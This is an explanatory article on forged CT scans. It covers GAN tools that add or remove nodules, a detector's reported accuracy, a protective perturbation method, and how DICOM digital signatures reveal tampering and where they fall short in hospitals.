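Small lesions could disappear even if the training set included them. Suppose a nodule covers 100 pixels of a 512-by-512 CT slice and is 80 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. Leaving it out adds about as much to the squared difference as an error of 1.6 grey levels in every pixel of the slice. The search could therefore return a picture that matches the rest of the chest slightly better but has no nodule. Samangouei and colleagues tested only digits, clothing and small photographs of faces, where the object to recognise fills most of the picture.

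### Searching a CT scan for a small forgery

A detector only has to find traces that the forger's software leaves behind, not repair the picture. Zhang and colleagues, who had calculated how few pixels each CT-GAN edit changes, built a two-stage detector for such edits.

In the first stage, a window of 32 by 32 pixels moves across a CT slice four pixels at a time. A small neural network estimates the probability that each window contains forged tissue, and the program combines these estimates into a map of the slice. In the second stage, the program counts how often different probabilities occur next to each other on the map. A second classifier uses these counts to classify the slice as altered or unaltered.

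To train and test the detector, the team used CT-GAN to make 3,540 altered samples, 1,776 with a nodule added and 1,764 with one removed. They took five altered and five unaltered slices for each sample, 35,400 in total. On 1,200 test slices, the detector's accuracy was 93.5%. It caught 90.5% of the altered slices and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the real ones. The same network's accuracy was only 65.8% when it received whole slices instead of the small window.

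The team trained a separate detector for each kind of edit, and accuracy was 90.0% for added nodules and 96.7% for removed ones. Removals may be harder for a radiologist to notice, but they still leave a patch of generated tissue that software can detect.

The 93.5% figure is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues chose the test slices at random from the whole collection, so neighbouring slices from the same edit could appear in both the training and test sets. The detector may have partly learned to recognise particular patients or edits.

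They also tested eight separate scans, six of them altered. The detector reported an edit only if it flagged at least nine of ten consecutive slices. Without this rule, a scan of 300 slices would produce about ten false alarms. The detector reportedly found every edit, although one scan has three edits in the text and only two in the results. Only two scans were unaltered, which is too few to estimate how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a hospital. The team also noted that it often flagged harmless details, such as folds in clothing.

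The study gives no accuracy for forgeries from an unfamiliar generator. It reports 99.8% on images from a CycleGAN, but the team had trained the detector on 8,000 images from that experiment. The task was also different, since the CycleGAN had removed artificial noise from whole slices instead of adding or removing disease. Zhang and colleagues say only that detection is worse for generators missing from the training data. It could be much worse, since the detector tested against Jekyll missed nearly all the forgeries of one disease after the attackers modified their generator.

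### Protecting a scan before the attack

*MITS-GAN* describes a way to protect a scan before anyone tampers with it. The method adds a small perturbation meant to make the attacker's network, CT-GAN, produce visible errors, so that a person can spot the forgery.

The protective generator $G$ takes a slice $x$ and random noise $\delta$ and produces a protected slice $x_p=G(x,\delta)$. During training, a fixed copy of CT-GAN, $M$, alters a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the protected slice. The generator's aim is roughly

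$$\min_G\;L_{\text{GAN}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[\|M(x_p)-x_p\|_2^2\big]$$

The first term keeps the protected slice similar to real ones. The second rewards the generator when CT-GAN's edit changes the slice a lot. The paper's formula has a plus sign before this term, but according to the text, training maximises it. The weight $\alpha$ was 1 in the best version.

The researchers used 888 CT scans, 80% of them for training, and compared their method with TAFIM, which was designed to protect photographs of faces. They measured similarity to the original scan on a scale where 1 means identical:

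| Comparison with the original scan | MITS-GAN | TAFIM |
|---|---|---|
| Whole slice, protected | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| Target square, protected but not yet altered | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| Target square, after CT-GAN altered it | 0.740 | 0.866 |

MITS-GAN therefore changed the scan less than TAFIM did, but CT-GAN's edit then changed the target square more. Part of the fall from 0.992 to 0.740 must come from the edit, because adding a tumour changes the square even in an unprotected scan. The study gives no result for unprotected scans, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the pattern caused. No radiologists looked at the results, and a person might not find the forgery suspicious even when the numerical difference is large.

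The pattern may not be as faint as the paper suggests. Its signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical change of about 4% of the brightness range, or 10 grey levels out of 255. Many attacks on classifiers use smaller changes. The researchers did not test whether diagnostic software still works on protected scans, so a hospital would need to check this with its own software.

The method also assumes that the attacker uses the same CT-GAN as the defender. A real attacker could train another copy on different scans or use a diffusion model, and the protection would then have to transfer to that model, just as an attack built on a stand-in model has to transfer to its target. The researchers suggest adding the pattern in the background after the scan, but an intruder on the hospital's network could intercept the scan before the pattern is added.

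### Signing the image

A digital signature can reveal a change to an image regardless of which program made it. Medical scans normally use the DICOM file format, which has a place for such signatures. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, describes a "creator" signature that a scanner can add to each image it produces. As Levy and colleagues explain, the basic procedure is simple:

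1. The scanner computes a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner should have. The result is the signature, which it stores in the file.
3. A workstation or diagnostic program decrypts the signature with the matching public key and computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the signed data or the signature.

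The recipient also has to know whose public key it is using. A certificate links the key to a particular system or manufacturer, but NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) leaves each site to decide how to create, check and distribute certificates. The 2026 edition still allows MD5, an old hash function that its inventors advise against using. Known attacks on MD5 mostly help someone who can prepare two files with the same hash, not an intruder who has to match the hash of an existing scan, but a hospital still has little reason to choose MD5 for new signatures.

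The creator signature must cover the pixels, any overlays, and the identifiers of the image, the study and the series. It also covers the creation time and equipment details when the file contains them. This minimum doesn't include the patient's name, so if a manufacturer signs nothing more, an attacker could put a different name on a genuine scan without invalidating the signature. A hospital could guard against this by signing more fields or comparing the study identifier with a separate record of who was scanned.

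A technician or physician can add an "authorization" signature when approving an image. According to NEMA, the signature shows that the pixels have not changed since that person saw them. It must also cover any information the person could verify on the screen, which may include the patient's name.

### What a valid signature can't prove

A valid signature shows that the signed data have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. Checking the signature detects small perturbations and forged tumours equally well if they were added after signing, and the recipient doesn't need examples of the attacker's work. But the signature doesn't show that the image was genuine when it was signed.

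If malicious software alters a scan inside the scanner before signing, the forged scan gets a valid signature. An insider with access to the private key can alter a scan later and sign it again. A dishonest clinic can sign forgeries with its own key. An authorization signature doesn't solve these problems, because a physician may approve a forged image in good faith.

An attacker without the key can delete the signature. The recipient will notice only if it expects every image to have one. Hospitals that receive many unsigned images from older machines or other clinics may find it hard to require signatures.

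Some systems that forward an image change the file's format in permitted ways, such as by removing padding, which can invalidate the signature even though the picture is the same. A system that follows NEMA's signature rules then removes the invalid signature and adds a new one covering the data it could verify on arrival. The next recipient must therefore trust the forwarding system as well as the scanner. An intruder who controls the forwarding system and its key could alter the image before signing it again.

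### From the standard to the hospital

Support for signatures is optional, and hospitals have been slow to adopt them. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed the slow adoption to the lack of a widely used system for managing keys and certificates. *Cybersecurity Protection for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) still listed certificate and signature management among the gaps in the available standards (a PACS is a hospital's image archive and the network around it). *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) found that many protections against attacks on these archives were not in common use.

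DCMTK, a toolkit for handling DICOM files, already includes the creator signature, and Levy and colleagues reported in 2022 that some scanners could sign images. They advised hospitals to turn on signatures wherever possible and to check them on the workstation or in the diagnostic program before any analysis. The check must come before the program resizes or converts the image, because either step would change the signed pixels.

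Encrypted connections are a more established protection, and the DICOM standard has included rules for them since 2000, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*. Encryption can stop an intruder from altering a scan as it travels between two machines, but not from changing it in the archive. The overview also describes a NIST guide to securing image archives, which recommends separate network zones and strict control over who can access the images. If these measures fail to prevent tampering, a signature helps reveal it.

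Radiologists can also compare a suspicious scan with the patient's earlier images and medical history. Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends this in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, and also suggests looking for the same finding in views from other angles. Checking other angles may not expose CT-GAN's changes, because a workstation can calculate those views from the same altered scan. The preliminary "scout" image is a better check because the scanner records it separately, though a small nodule may not be visible there.

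Desjardins wants receiving systems to warn users when a signature is missing or invalid, but said that manufacturers had not implemented most of DICOM's security features. Hospitals can ask for these features in purchase contracts, and Desjardins argued that manufacturers have little incentive to provide them otherwise.
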